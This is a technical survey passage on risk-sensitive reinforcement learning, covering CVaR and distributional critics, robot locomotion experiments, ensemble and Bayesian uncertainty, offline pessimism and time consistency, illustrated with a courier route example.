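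They ran QR-DQN, DQN and PPO with six random seeds on four tasks. In two tasks, the agent suppresses the chaos as it learns to hold the system at a fixed point, and QR-DQN had only a marginal or inconsistent advantage over DQN. In the other two, a weak swimmer has to use chaotic currents to reach a goal, and QR-DQN clearly outperformed DQN. PPO, with an ordinary critic, learned about five times faster than either and reached the highest returns on all but one task. For these problems, the choice between Q-learning and policy gradients mattered more than the choice of critic.

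### A four-legged robot with adjustable caution

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) adds a quantile critic to PPO and trains a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. For each command in training, the program draws a risk parameter β between −1.5 and 1.5, passes it to the policy as an input and uses it to compute the advantages. An operator can then adjust β to make the robot more or less cautious while it walks.

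With the risk measure switched off, the distributional version of PPO reached an average return of 27.62 over ten trained policies, compared with 27.86 for ordinary PPO. Learning the distribution did not improve average performance here, though the settings had been tuned for ordinary PPO.

The risk parameter changed the robot's behaviour. On a simulated obstacle course, the robot with the risk-averse setting descended steep stairs safely every time but did not climb a 55 cm barrier. With the risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on the stairs in most attempts. In a separate simulated test, average return generally rose as the setting became more cautious. Two alternatives that built risk preferences into the reward did worse. One of them, at its most cautious setting, gave no reward for following the speed command, so the robot learned to stand still. Schneider and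 colleagues trained only one policy per method for this comparison.

On the real robot they commanded ANYmal to walk up two steps at 1.2 m/s, 45 times in total:

| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

The robot could not climb the high step in any setting, and only the risk-averse policy usually kept it from trying. The difference is large even with seven trials each. On the low step, the risk-seeking policy failed least often and succeeded most often, perhaps because climbing hesitantly is dangerous, but eight trials are too few to tell.

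### From a privileged teacher to a depth camera

Training a policy directly on camera images is slow because the simulator has to render every view. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated Toyota robot with a wheeled base and an arm in two stages. They first trained a teacher that received exact terrain heights instead of images, using the quadruped method with 200 quantiles and a β between −1 and 1. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using depth images of 87 by 58 pixels. The student controlled the robot, and the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation the student reached. A policy trained directly on depth images failed to learn the navigation task.

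The policy received β as an input but the critic did not. The critic therefore predicted a single distribution of returns for a mixture of bold and cautious behaviour, which may blur the tail that the risk measure depends on.

Groom and colleagues tested the students on picking up a cube and on navigating among obstacles, one of which moved at random. They ran each setting 800 times, 25 times in each of 32 environments. The students performed about as well overall as risk-neutral ones. In the navigation task, the gap between teacher and student stayed roughly constant as β changed, so the imitation preserved the teacher's sensitivity to risk. It did so best for behaviour with a large weight in the reward.

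The evidence for better worst-case results is narrower, coming from another 800 runs per setting in one deliberately hard case, with the cube near the limit of the robot's reach. Risk-averse students had a better average over their worst 20% of runs. Risk-seeking students had a higher overall average but more variation, because they grasped sooner and sometimes badly. The risk-aware behaviour weakened at the extremes of β.

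On the cube task, ordinary PPO failed to learn, while the risk-neutral version with a distributional critic succeeded. Unlike the quadruped result, this supports the second claimed benefit. However, Groom and colleagues did not search extensively for good settings, so a better-tuned PPO might have learned the task. All their tests were in simulation.

### Aiming at the return of the whole episode

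Both robot methods apply the risk measure to the return still to come, in every state. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* uses the quantiles to apply it once, to the return of the whole episode. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Read the quantiles that the critic predicts at the start of the episode, and build from them a function h that assigns a value to each possible total return.
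2. Train the policy to maximise the average of h, with the rewards collected so far and the accumulated discount as extra inputs.

For CVaR, h is flat above the α-quantile, so using it is a form of return capping with the cap taken from the critic. For an equal mix of the average and CVaR at α = 0.5, each extra point of return has a weight of 1.5 below the median and 0.5 above it.

The paper proves that, if both steps succeed, alternating between them never makes the objective worse, but this doesn't guarantee the best policy. Suppose the courier's agent starts on route B with α = 0.5. Route B's median return is −20, and with h built from that median, B scores −36 and A scores −40. The agent therefore stays on B, although A's true CVaR is −30. It would have stayed on A if it had started there.

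The tests compare versions of TD3, an actor-critic method whose policy always takes the same action in the same state. Online agents collect their own data, while offline agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. The simulated robots incur random penalties for unsafe speeds or postures, and the HIV task involves choosing drug doses over 1,000 days. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and each pair gives the average and then the CVaR, at α = 0.1 for HIV and 0.2 elsewhere:

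| Task | Ordinary TD3 | Mix of average and CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, online | 82.2 / 76.4 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Hopper, online | 100.1 / 95.3 | 101.2 / 99.1 |
| Walker, online | 82.3 / 67.0 | 97.2 / 93.6 |
| Cheetah, offline | 52.8 / 43.2 | 52.8 / 38.6 |
| Hopper, offline | 68.3 / 56.6 | 54.2 / 43.4 |
| Walker, offline | 86.3 / 69.8 | 88.7 / 81.9 |
| HIV treatment, offline | 71.8 / 37.3 | 76.0 / 43.7 |

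Online, the risk-averse agents did better on both measures. Avoiding risk can also raise the average return in these tasks. A fast cheetah, for example, risks a penalty of 70 with probability 0.1 at every step, or 7 on average, so avoiding it helps a risk-neutral agent too. Offline, the results were mixed, and on the hopper, risk aversion lowered even the CVaR it was meant to raise. Results also varied widely across the five training runs on several tasks.

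The ordinary agents in this table also lack a distributional critic, so the comparison combines the two claimed benefits. A portfolio experiment helps to separate them. Agents learned offline to divide money among US shares, gold and cash, and were tested on the last fifth of twenty years of daily prices. Ordinary TD3 had an average of 100.0 and a CVaR of 0.8. Adding a distributional critic without risk aversion left the scores almost unchanged, at 99.2 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on CVaR, the average fell by about 15% to 84.5, but CVaR rose to 30.7. Pure CVaR scored 87.4 and 33.2, but its CVaR had a standard deviation of 40.6 across training runs, compared with 15.9 for the 80% weighting.

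### Rare outcomes and unfamiliar ones

That instability fits a more general weakness of CVaR at low levels. The lowest of 200 quantiles sits at the 0.25% level, so only one return in 400 should fall below it, and CVaR at α = 0.01 depends on just two such quantiles. Groom and colleagues found that performance fell severely when they ran their CVaR policies at levels below 0.05, and they suspect noisy estimates of the tail. The 2025 actor-critic paper gives the same explanation for the offline hopper. Training on a fixed set of recordings makes the problem worse, because the agent cannot collect more bad outcomes. The CVaR variant also did worst among those Schneider and colleagues tested.

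More data would improve the estimate of the tail, but Dabney and colleagues point out that the predicted spread describes the randomness of the returns, not the error in the critic's own estimates. A critic fitted to the courier's ten clear trips over the bridge therefore puts every quantile at −20, and no choice of α makes the agent cautious. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the critic's distribution means assuming that all uncertainty is aleatoric, and they consider it vital for a robot to be averse to epistemic uncertainty when its surroundings differ from those in training.

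## Accounting for what the agent does not know

A critic trained only on clear trips over the bridge makes the same prediction after ten trips as after ten thousand. To act cautiously where it lacks data, the agent needs an estimate of how wrong its predictions could be.

### Estimating ignorance

The classical approach is Bayesian. The designer chooses a prior distribution over possible environments, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior distribution as data come in. With a uniform prior over transition probabilities, this reduces to counting. Each possible outcome starts with a count of 1, which increases by 1 every time the outcome occurs. After ten clear trips the courier has counts of 11 for "clear" and 1 for "jam", so the posterior mean of the jam probability is 1/12. The posterior probability that the jam probability exceeds x is (1 − x)¹¹, which drops to 5% at about x = 0.24.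 The agent can therefore be 95% sure that jams occur on fewer than 24% of days.

Counting requires a list of states, which a walking robot doesn't have, and exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable for large problems. The common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from the same data. They start from different random parameters, and often each gets its own random resample of the data. Where data are plentiful the networks end up with similar predictions, and where data are scarce they can differ. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measure the uncertainty about action a in state s as

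U(s, a) = standard deviation of μ₁(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a),

where μᵢ is the average outcome that network i predicts. Using averages removes most of the randomness of the environment. In a test with two slot machines, where the data covered only one, the disagreement was about ten times larger for the machine that was missing from the data. An ensemble of critics works in the same way, except that the networks predict returns.

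### Penalties, bonuses and risk measures

The agent can subtract λU from the reward of an uncertain action, which makes it pessimistic, or add λU, which makes it optimistic, where U is its estimated uncertainty and λ is a weight. It can also apply a risk measure to the posterior. For example, it can rank the possible environments by the policy's average return in each, then average those returns over the worst fraction α of environments. EPOpt does something similar with simulators, but the designer supplies its distribution over them, whereas a posterior narrows as data accumulate.

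For the courier after ten clear trips, the choice of rule decides the route:

| What the agent uses to judge route B | Jam probability | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% lower bound | 0.005 | −20.4 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.083 | −26.7 | B |
| Worst half of the posterior (CVaR, α = 0.5) | 0.139 | −31.1 | A |
| 95% upper bound | 0.24 | −39 | A |

With a penalty, the switch happens at a λ of about 0.54, because the posterior standard deviation of route B's average return is 6.1 minutes.

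### Optimism for explorers, pessimism for fixed data

An agent that judges the bridge by the upper bound takes the back streets, where it learns nothing about the bridge, so the bound stays at 0.24 however long the agent works. If the true jam probability is 0.05, route B would average −24, and the agent loses 6 minutes on every trip.

Using the posterior mean is not safe either. If the eleventh trip runs into a jam, the mean rises to 2/13 and route B's value drops to −32.3, so the agent switches to the back streets and never returns, even if the jam was bad luck. An agent that uses the lower bound would still put the jam probability at about 0.03 and keep taking the bridge. It switches only when even the lower bound exceeds 0.125. If it is too optimistic, its own trips provide the data to correct its estimate. Optimism therefore suits an agent that can still explore and can withstand the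 bad trips, but not a van that a single accident would destroy.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset during training, so nothing corrects an optimistic error, and the search for the best policy makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the dataset contains ten trips on each of twenty roads that take as long as route B but have a jam probability of 0.2. Each road averages −36, which is worse than the back streets. The chance that ten trips on a given road show no jam is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the twenty roads shows none. An agent that uses observed frequencies picks that road, expecting −20, and gets −36 on average. An agent that uses the posterior mean with a uniform prior expects −26.7 and makes the same mistake. A pessimistic agent that uses the upper bound on the jam probability expects −39 at best from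 these roads, so it correctly takes route A.

The same thing happens with learned value estimates, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. The agent also uses each estimate to compute those for earlier states, so the errors can spread through the whole value function.

### Early experiments with adaptive caution

Two experiments from 2021 show what caution about ignorance can do and what it costs. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, used the cart-pole task. They trained an ensemble on random movements after deleting every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. At each step, a planner simulated many sequences of actions with the ensemble and scored each sequence as

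predicted reward − βω,

where ω is the variance of the predicted states across simulations with different networks. Over three runs, the penalty reduced the time the agent spent in the deleted region, without any rule that forbade it. It also lowered the reward, and β controlled the trade-off. This is a clean test of whether the agent avoids the unfamiliar, but not of whether it avoids danger, because a pole leaning 7° is in no worse trouble than one leaning 5°.

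Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed risk level of a distributional agent with one that depends on how novel the current state is. They measured novelty with two networks. One has random parameters that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent visits. The prediction error u is small for familiar states and larger for new ones. The agent then uses CVaR at level

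α = exp(−u),

with u scaled by its running average. A completely familiar state gives α = 1, the ordinary average, a state of average novelty gives 0.37, and one three times as novel gives 0.05.

The test used a simulated two-legged walker that crosses obstacles and fails when it falls. The adaptive agent had the lowest failure rate throughout training. By the end it failed about a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with a fixed risk level. Caution that did not adjust to the agent's experience therefore led to more falls than no caution. Two of the fixed-risk agents, at α = 0.5 and 0.75, still earned more reward than the adaptive agent because the reward depended mainly on distance.

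These results come from five training runs. The method also has difficulty with exploration, and on a simulated ant some runs stayed cautious, explored little and performed poorly. It assumes that new states are likely to be dangerous. Schubert and colleagues argue that agents learn to avoid failure, so they rarely encounter states near it. The assumption is plausible when failure means falling over, but less so when the best behaviour involves states the agent has not visited.

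### Risk measures over the posterior

More recent work applies the risk measure directly to the posterior. Wang and Zhou (2025) prove in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that, with N observations, CVaR over the posterior understates a policy's true value by an amount that, on average, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the courier at α = 0.5 and a true jam probability of 0.1, the gap is about 19/√N minutes, or 1.9 minutes after 100 trips and 0.6 after 1,000. When the prior is also taken into account, the agent would accept the bridge after about 150 trips with a typical number of jams. More data does not reduce caution about chance, so with the same α applied to the trips themselves, route B remains worth −36.

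The algorithm draws about 1/α environments from the posterior, finds the policy with the best CVaR across them, follows it for a few steps, updates the posterior and repeats. With a single draw it becomes Thompson sampling, an older method that picks one plausible environment at random and acts as if it were the true one. The draws differ each time, so an uncertain option sometimes looks good and the agent tries it. A more cautious agent has a smaller α and uses more draws, so uncertain options look good less often and it explores less.

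Wang and Zhou tested the algorithm on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with slippery ice and four holes. The player does not know the probability of climbing out of a hole. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, over 500 repetitions. The versions with α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all had less regret than Thompson sampling. (Wang and Zhou number the levels the other way round, so their 0.9 is α = 0.1 here.) The best level was α = 0.01 when each attempt to climb out succeeded with probability 0.1, and α = 0.2 when it succeeded with probability 0.6 or 0.8. But the computation took 253 seconds at α = 0.01, compared with 34 at α = 0.1 and 10 for Thompson sampling.

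So some pessimism can help even an agent that is free to explore, at least when mistakes lead to large losses and the algorithm keeps some randomness. The benefit may not last. In a separate test with ten options, the version with α = 0.1 had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds and the highest after 200,000. For general reinforcement-learning problems, Wang and Zhou could prove a bound on regret only after adding an exploration bonus, which makes the agent more optimistic.

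Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for chance and another for ignorance, so a designer can set the two separately. After the courier's ten clear trips, CVaR at α = 0.5 gives route B these values:

| Applied to | Value of B |
|---|---|
| Neither (plain average) | −26.7 |
| Ignorance only | −31.1 |
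| Chance only | −33.3 |
| Both | −42.3 |

In one of their tests, an agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and bets on whether the next throw will produce more or fewer. They trained it with coins that land heads 60% of the time and tested it with other coins, whose chance of heads ranged at most from 30% to 90%. Using CVaR over the posterior instead of the mean lowered the worst-case cost across the test environments, as it did in an inventory task.

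This protection is limited because the posterior describes only uncertainty about the training environment. As data accumulate, it narrows around the 60% coins, and both versions converge to the same policy. Any robustness to different coins therefore comes from the agent's incomplete knowledge of the training coins, and Han and colleagues suggest that stopping training early might increase it.

Their two tests on market data gave the opposite result. In each, the agent had sold an option on a Chinese share index and traded the index each month to limit its losses. On one index, it lost 96 yuan using the mean over the posterior and 401 using CVaR. On the other, it lost 99 and 190. Both versions beat a standard hedging formula, which lost 455 yuan on the first index and 253 on the second. But the two tests cover almost the same twelve months, so together they are little more than one sample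 of the market.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Most offline methods are pessimistic. Some subtract a penalty from simulated rewards when an ensemble's predictions differ, some lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Ni and colleagues treat these as versions of the robust problem whose uncertainty set contains every model consistent with the data.

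They used the two slot machines to show when this goes wrong. The machine in the data pays out half the time, and the agent gets 100 pulls after training. If the penalty is large enough, the agent never tries the other machine. An agent that instead maximises its average return over the ensemble, and remembers its earlier pulls, tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Although this agent was trained offline, it can still learn during use, so the argument for exploration applies again.

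Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends the idea to simulated robots. It trains 100 networks to predict the environment and treats them as equally likely candidates. Each simulated episode uses one network throughout, much as domain randomization uses one simulator. The policy has a memory, which lets it infer which network is in use. The program ends the simulation when the disagreement U exceeds its largest value in the dataset.

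Removing the penalty brings back the problem of values that are too high. Ni and colleagues counter it with long simulations. The training target for a value estimate is

the sum of H simulated rewards + γᴴ × the estimated value of the last state,

with the rewards discounted as usual. At γ = 0.99, the last estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256, so long simulations rely mainly on predicted rewards. When the program cut simulations short at a stricter threshold, value estimates grew far too high and performance often collapsed to near zero.

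Against the best pessimistic methods in their comparison, the average scores were:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows count only competing methods that also learn a model of the environment, so pessimistic methods are still ahead on average, and by a wide margin in the mazes. NEUBAY set the best score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of these improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but reasonably varied data, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow data. This only partly fits the slot-machine example, since narrow data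 also give the networks the least to learn from.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY isolates the effect of pessimism better than comparing different algorithms. On the D4RL tasks, a light penalty left the average at about 80, and the heaviest lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Removing the agent's memory lowered the D4RL average only to 75.8 and slightly raised the NeoRL average, so adapting during use can't explain much of the performance on those tasks. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, but someone with only a dataset could not do it, so all these scores are probably too favourable.

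*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also argues against pessimism. It cites findings that offline agents generalise better when they cover more states and actions, and infers that pessimism may hurt generalisation. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should leave it able to explore and correct its mistakes. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, and that high-stakes deployment favours it. They also note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with use, so the evidence for their position is still thin.

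### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

All the ensemble methods depend on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong, but the networks can all make the same mistake. The courier's ten trips were all clear, so every random resample of them is too, and every network can learn that the bridge never jams. The disagreement and the penalty are then zero for any value of λ. The Bayesian courier avoids this only because its prior began with a count of 1 for jams.

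Far from the data, the networks can also make the same mistake. Suppose the recorded trips all took place in light traffic, where each extra hundred cars adds about a minute. Networks of the same design may all extend that linear trend to rush hour and predict similar travel times, although real rush-hour traffic comes to a standstill. A planner that penalises disagreement would then send the courier into the jam. NEUBAY has the same weakness, because its simulations continue as long as the networks agree.

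Larger ensembles help to some extent. In the 2025 experiments by Ni and colleagues, cutting the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 65.9. This suggests that small ensembles miss some of the uncertainty. Even 100 networks may not capture all of it, because adding networks doesn't correct an error they all share. In the 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues describe disagreement between networks as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and list more reliable estimates as an open problem.

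An exact posterior has a similar limitation, because it gives zero probability to any outcome the prior excludes. The courier's prior allows only a clear bridge or a 100-minute trip. If the bridge can also close for a day, no risk measure over the posterior will make the agent prepare for that.

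## Risk over long horizons

An agent usually makes many decisions in an episode and can reconsider its plan after each one. A plan with the best CVaR at the start may not have the best CVaR later in the episode. This problem doesn't arise with the average return, because a plan that has the best average at the start still has the best average in every state it leads to.

### A plan that changes when the storm arrives

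Half of the courier's days are now clear, with a return of −10 and no choice to make. The other half are stormy, and the courier has to choose between routes A and B, with the same returns as before. The goal is the best CVaR at α = 0.5.

In the morning the courier does not yet know the weather. Every stormy trip takes longer than every clear one, so the worst half of its outcomes is the stormy days. The CVaR of a plan is therefore the average over those days, which is −28 with route B and −30 with route A, so the courier plans to take B. If a storm arrives, the courier applies the same measure to the trip ahead. The worst half of those outcomes contains all the jams, so B now has a CVaR of −36 and the courier switches to A, even though the morning plan already allowed for a storm. Measured by the morning CVaR, a courier that always switches scores −30, 2 minutes worse than one that sticks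 to its plan.

Time consistency rules this out. Coache and Jaimungal define it roughly as the requirement that if two options are identical today, and one will be at least as good as the other tomorrow whatever happens, that option must not be judged worse today. The courier's plan A is as good as plan B on clear days and better in a storm, yet B is judged better in the morning.

The morning calculation uses a static risk measure, applied once to the return of the whole episode. A nested measure starts at the last decision and works back. In the storm it gives −30 for A and −36 for B, so the courier picks A. The morning value is then the CVaR of −10 and −30, each with probability one half, which is −30. With B it would be −36, so a courier using the nested measure plans A in the morning and still chooses it in the storm.

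Coache and Jaimungal call the plan that maximises a static measure a precommitment strategy. Such a strategy can be rational. If the company cares about the worst half of all its days, it should want the courier to take the bridge in a storm. But the strategy is hard to compute, because the right action in the storm depends on what the courier was comparing in the morning, which the current state doesn't record.

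### Adding the reward so far to the state

One remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott developed in 2011, is to add the missing information to the state. As in return capping, the agent minimises its average shortfall below a fixed threshold y. Because this is an ordinary average, the Bellman equation works again, provided the state includes how much of y is left after the rewards already collected. A separate search then finds the best y.

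For the courier, y = −20 is a budget of 20 minutes. In the storm, route A exceeds the budget by 10 minutes, and route B exceeds it by an average of 0.1 × 80 = 8 minutes. The courier therefore takes B, as planned. If all days were stormy, the best budget would be 30 minutes and the courier would take A, as it did with return capping.

The best action can also vary within an episode. If the courier makes other deliveries before this one, it should take the back streets when it has more than about 22 minutes left and the bridge when it has less. An agent that observes only the traffic can't follow this rule.

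Tracking the remaining budget makes the problem larger. The budget is a continuous number, so even a task with ten states now has infinitely many. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes two further drawbacks of the 2011 method. First, the agent gets no feedback until the end, when the program calculates the shortfall. Second, the Bellman equation has the right solution only within a narrow class of unbounded functions. Among bounded functions, such as an ordinary table of values, its only solution is zero everywhere, which contains no information about what to do.

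Their remedy is to charge the agent for its shortfall as it arises. If z is the remaining budget and r the reward of the current step, the new reward is

z₋ − (z + r)₋,

where x₋ is the size of x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. Take a budget of 20 minutes and a 30-minute trip in six legs of 5 minutes. The old method gives nothing until the end and then −10. The new one gives 0 for each of the first four legs and −5 for each of the last two. The total is the same, but the agent can see which legs cost it something. Muni and colleagues prove that the new equation has exactly one bounded solution, which gives the correct CVaR, and that repeated updates converge to it.

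To handle the continuous budget, they round it to a grid with spacing Δ. The resulting policy's CVaR is then at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

below the best possible. The guarantee weakens as the horizon grows and as α shrinks. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the error could reach 1,980 times the spacing. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a guarantee to within one point would need about 400,000 budget values for every state. This is a worst case, and much coarser grids can work.

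Muni and colleagues used 5,000 budget values in a grid world where a robot is penalized 1 for each step and 10 for each crater, and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. They trained with ten random seeds and tested each policy on 10,000 episodes. At low α, the policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Somewhere between α = 0.5 and 0.6, the robot switched from a short corridor to a longer route with less risk of entering a crater. One training run produced policies for every α from 0.01 to 1, because changing α only changes the starting budget. The method has been tested only with tables of values, so its performance with neural networks on large tasks is unknown.

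### Tracking a risk level instead

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a different extra variable, a running risk level between 0 and 1. The courier starts at 0.5. In a storm, every outcome belongs to the worst half, so the level rises to 1 and the courier compares plain averages and chooses route B, as planned. The risk level is easier to put on a grid than a budget without natural limits, and many later papers adopted the idea.

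But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the algorithm can miss the best policy no matter how fine the grid is. In the adversarial form of CVaR described earlier, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the worst shift in probabilities for that policy. The error arises because the algorithm reverses this order, which lets the agent adapt its action to the shift.

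Changing one number in the storm example is enough to expose the error. Let the trip on a clear day take 25 minutes instead of 10:

- If the courier plans A, the worst half is the stormy days, and the CVaR is −30.
- If it plans B, the worst half consists of the jams (5% of all days) and 25-minute trips, and the CVaR is (0.05 × (−100) + 0.45 × (−25)) / 0.5 = −32.5.

The best plan is therefore A, at −30. In the algorithm, the adversary first puts a share w of the weight on storms, and the courier's risk level in a storm becomes w. The courier then picks A if w is below 0.8 and B if it is above, because the two routes tie at a level of 0.8. The adversary does best at exactly w = 0.8, which gives

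0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × (−30) = −29.

No policy achieves −29. And since the routes tie at that level, the algorithm may well return B, whose true CVaR is −32.5.

The result contradicts two theorems in the paper by Chow and colleagues and claims in several later papers, including Rigter and colleagues' 2021 paper on a method for agents that are unsure which environment they are in. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when the agent optimises its policy. They also found that a published decomposition of the entropic value at risk, a related measure that limits the adversary's Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. A decomposition of the plain quantile is correct, and methods that track the reward accumulated so far are unaffected.

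Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, asked whether a better algorithm could fix the approach. They proved that when a policy's actions depend on the running risk level, the computed value can exceed the policy's true CVaR but never fall below it. In the example, a courier that takes A up to a level of 0.8 and B above it has a computed value of −29 and a true CVaR of −30. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting level, whatever algorithm produces it. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. These results don't rule out the single training run of Muni and colleagues, because their policies depend on the remaining budget instead of the risk level.

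### Applying the measure at every step

A designer who insists on time consistency has little choice about the form of the measure. Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that under three mild conditions, every time-consistent measure can be written as

r₀ + ρ₀(r₁ + ρ₁(r₂ + …)),

where each ρ is a risk measure for a single step. The conditions are that a stream of zeros is worth zero, that a stream which is never worse does not score lower, and that adding a known amount to today's reward raises the value by that amount. With CVaR at each step, the Bellman equation becomes

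v(s) = max over a: r(s, a) + CVaR of v(s′) at level α.

It needs no extra variable, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds. At α = 0.5, the adversary can up to double the probability of any outcome at each step. Over ten steps, it can make a path up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, whereas under static CVaR at the same level, the path's probability can at most double. For ten trips over the bridge, the chance of ten jams rises from one in 10 billion to about one in 10 million. A static measure would need α of about 0.001 to allow this. The factor of 1,024 overstates the overall caution, though, because the adversary can at most double the jam rate on any one trip. The ten trips have a value of −360 under nested CVaR, compared with about −613 under static CVaR at α = 1/1,024.

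Over many trips, the nested agent ignores the fact that good and bad luck even out:

| Route taken on every trip | Average | Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 trips | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| B, 10 trips | −280 | −336 | −360 |
| A, 100 trips | −3,000 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| B, 100 trips | −2,800 | −2,990 | −3,600 |

With ten trips, the back streets are better under both measures. With a hundred, the bridge is slightly better under static CVaR, but its nested value is still −36 per trip. A designer could choose a milder level for each step, and α would have to be about 0.93 to keep the total factor at 2 over ten steps. But at that level a single trip over the bridge has a value of −28.6 and the courier takes it every time, so hardly any caution is left.

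Because of the extra caution, the nested value of −36 per trip also covers a jam rate that has permanently doubled to 0.2. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 gives no guarantee against that change over a long episode. Nested CVaR therefore suits a designer who fears that the model is wrong at every step better than one who fears an unlucky year.

Nested values are also harder to learn. The agent has to estimate the risk of each transition, and this risk depends nonlinearly on probabilities, so one observed transition is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by using a different risk measure. The method draws N next states from the same state, which requires a simulator, and uses the average value of the worst one. With N = 2, the probability that at least one of two trips over the bridge hits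 a jam is 0.19, so route B is worth −20 − 80 × 0.19 = −35.2. Two samples give an unbiased estimate of this value.

They prove that over K episodes of H steps, the total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than

d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K,

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. The factor N^(H−1) is 512 for N = 2 and ten steps. At N = 2, each extra step doubles it, so the guarantee needs about four times as many episodes to keep the average loss per episode the same. This is only an upper bound, and learning may go better in practice, but it gives no reassurance about tasks with hundreds of steps.

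Some methods are neither static nor nested. Muni and colleagues cite Lim and Malik (2022), who found that an agent can fail to be optimal for either kind of measure if it uses a distributional critic to pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. The quadruped and mobile-manipulation robots learned in a related way, so it is hard to say which long-run objective they were maximising.

### Discounting and fading risk aversion

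The entropic objective is a static measure that is also time-consistent, provided there is no discounting. If the agent has already earned x and G′ is the return still to come, then

(1/β) log E[exp(β(x + G′))] = x + (1/β) log E[exp(βG′)].

The past adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change their order. At β = −0.01, the courier in the original storm example prefers A both in the storm (−30 against −31.6) and in the morning (−20.5 against −21.4).

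Discounting breaks this consistency over time. Viewed from time 0, the return from step t onward is multiplied by γᵗ, so the agent should judge it with βγᵗ instead of β. The courier prefers the back streets only while βγᵗ is below about −0.0061. With β = −0.01 and γ = 0.99 per trip, the plan made at the start is to take the back streets for the first fifty trips and the bridge from then on. But a courier that replans at trip 50 with β = −0.01 would still avoid the bridge. Applying the same β afresh at each step would restore consistency, but that is a nested objective, under which the agent's caution does not fade.

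Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that this fading happens for a wide class of smooth objectives. For the entropic one they also bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy after step T:

|β| × Δ² × D² / 8,

where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the sum of all discount weights from step T on. For the courier with one bridge or back-street trip per step, Δ = 80. If it stops being cautious after 500 trips, it loses at most about 3.5 minutes out of a discounted total of around 3,000. After 200 trips the bound is over 1,400 minutes, which says very little.

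Risk aversion fades differently under CVaR, because the rewards still to come eventually become too small to move the total across the threshold y. If the total is above y by then, the agent's actions no longer affect the objective. If it is below y, every further unit of reward counts equally, so the agent becomes risk-neutral.

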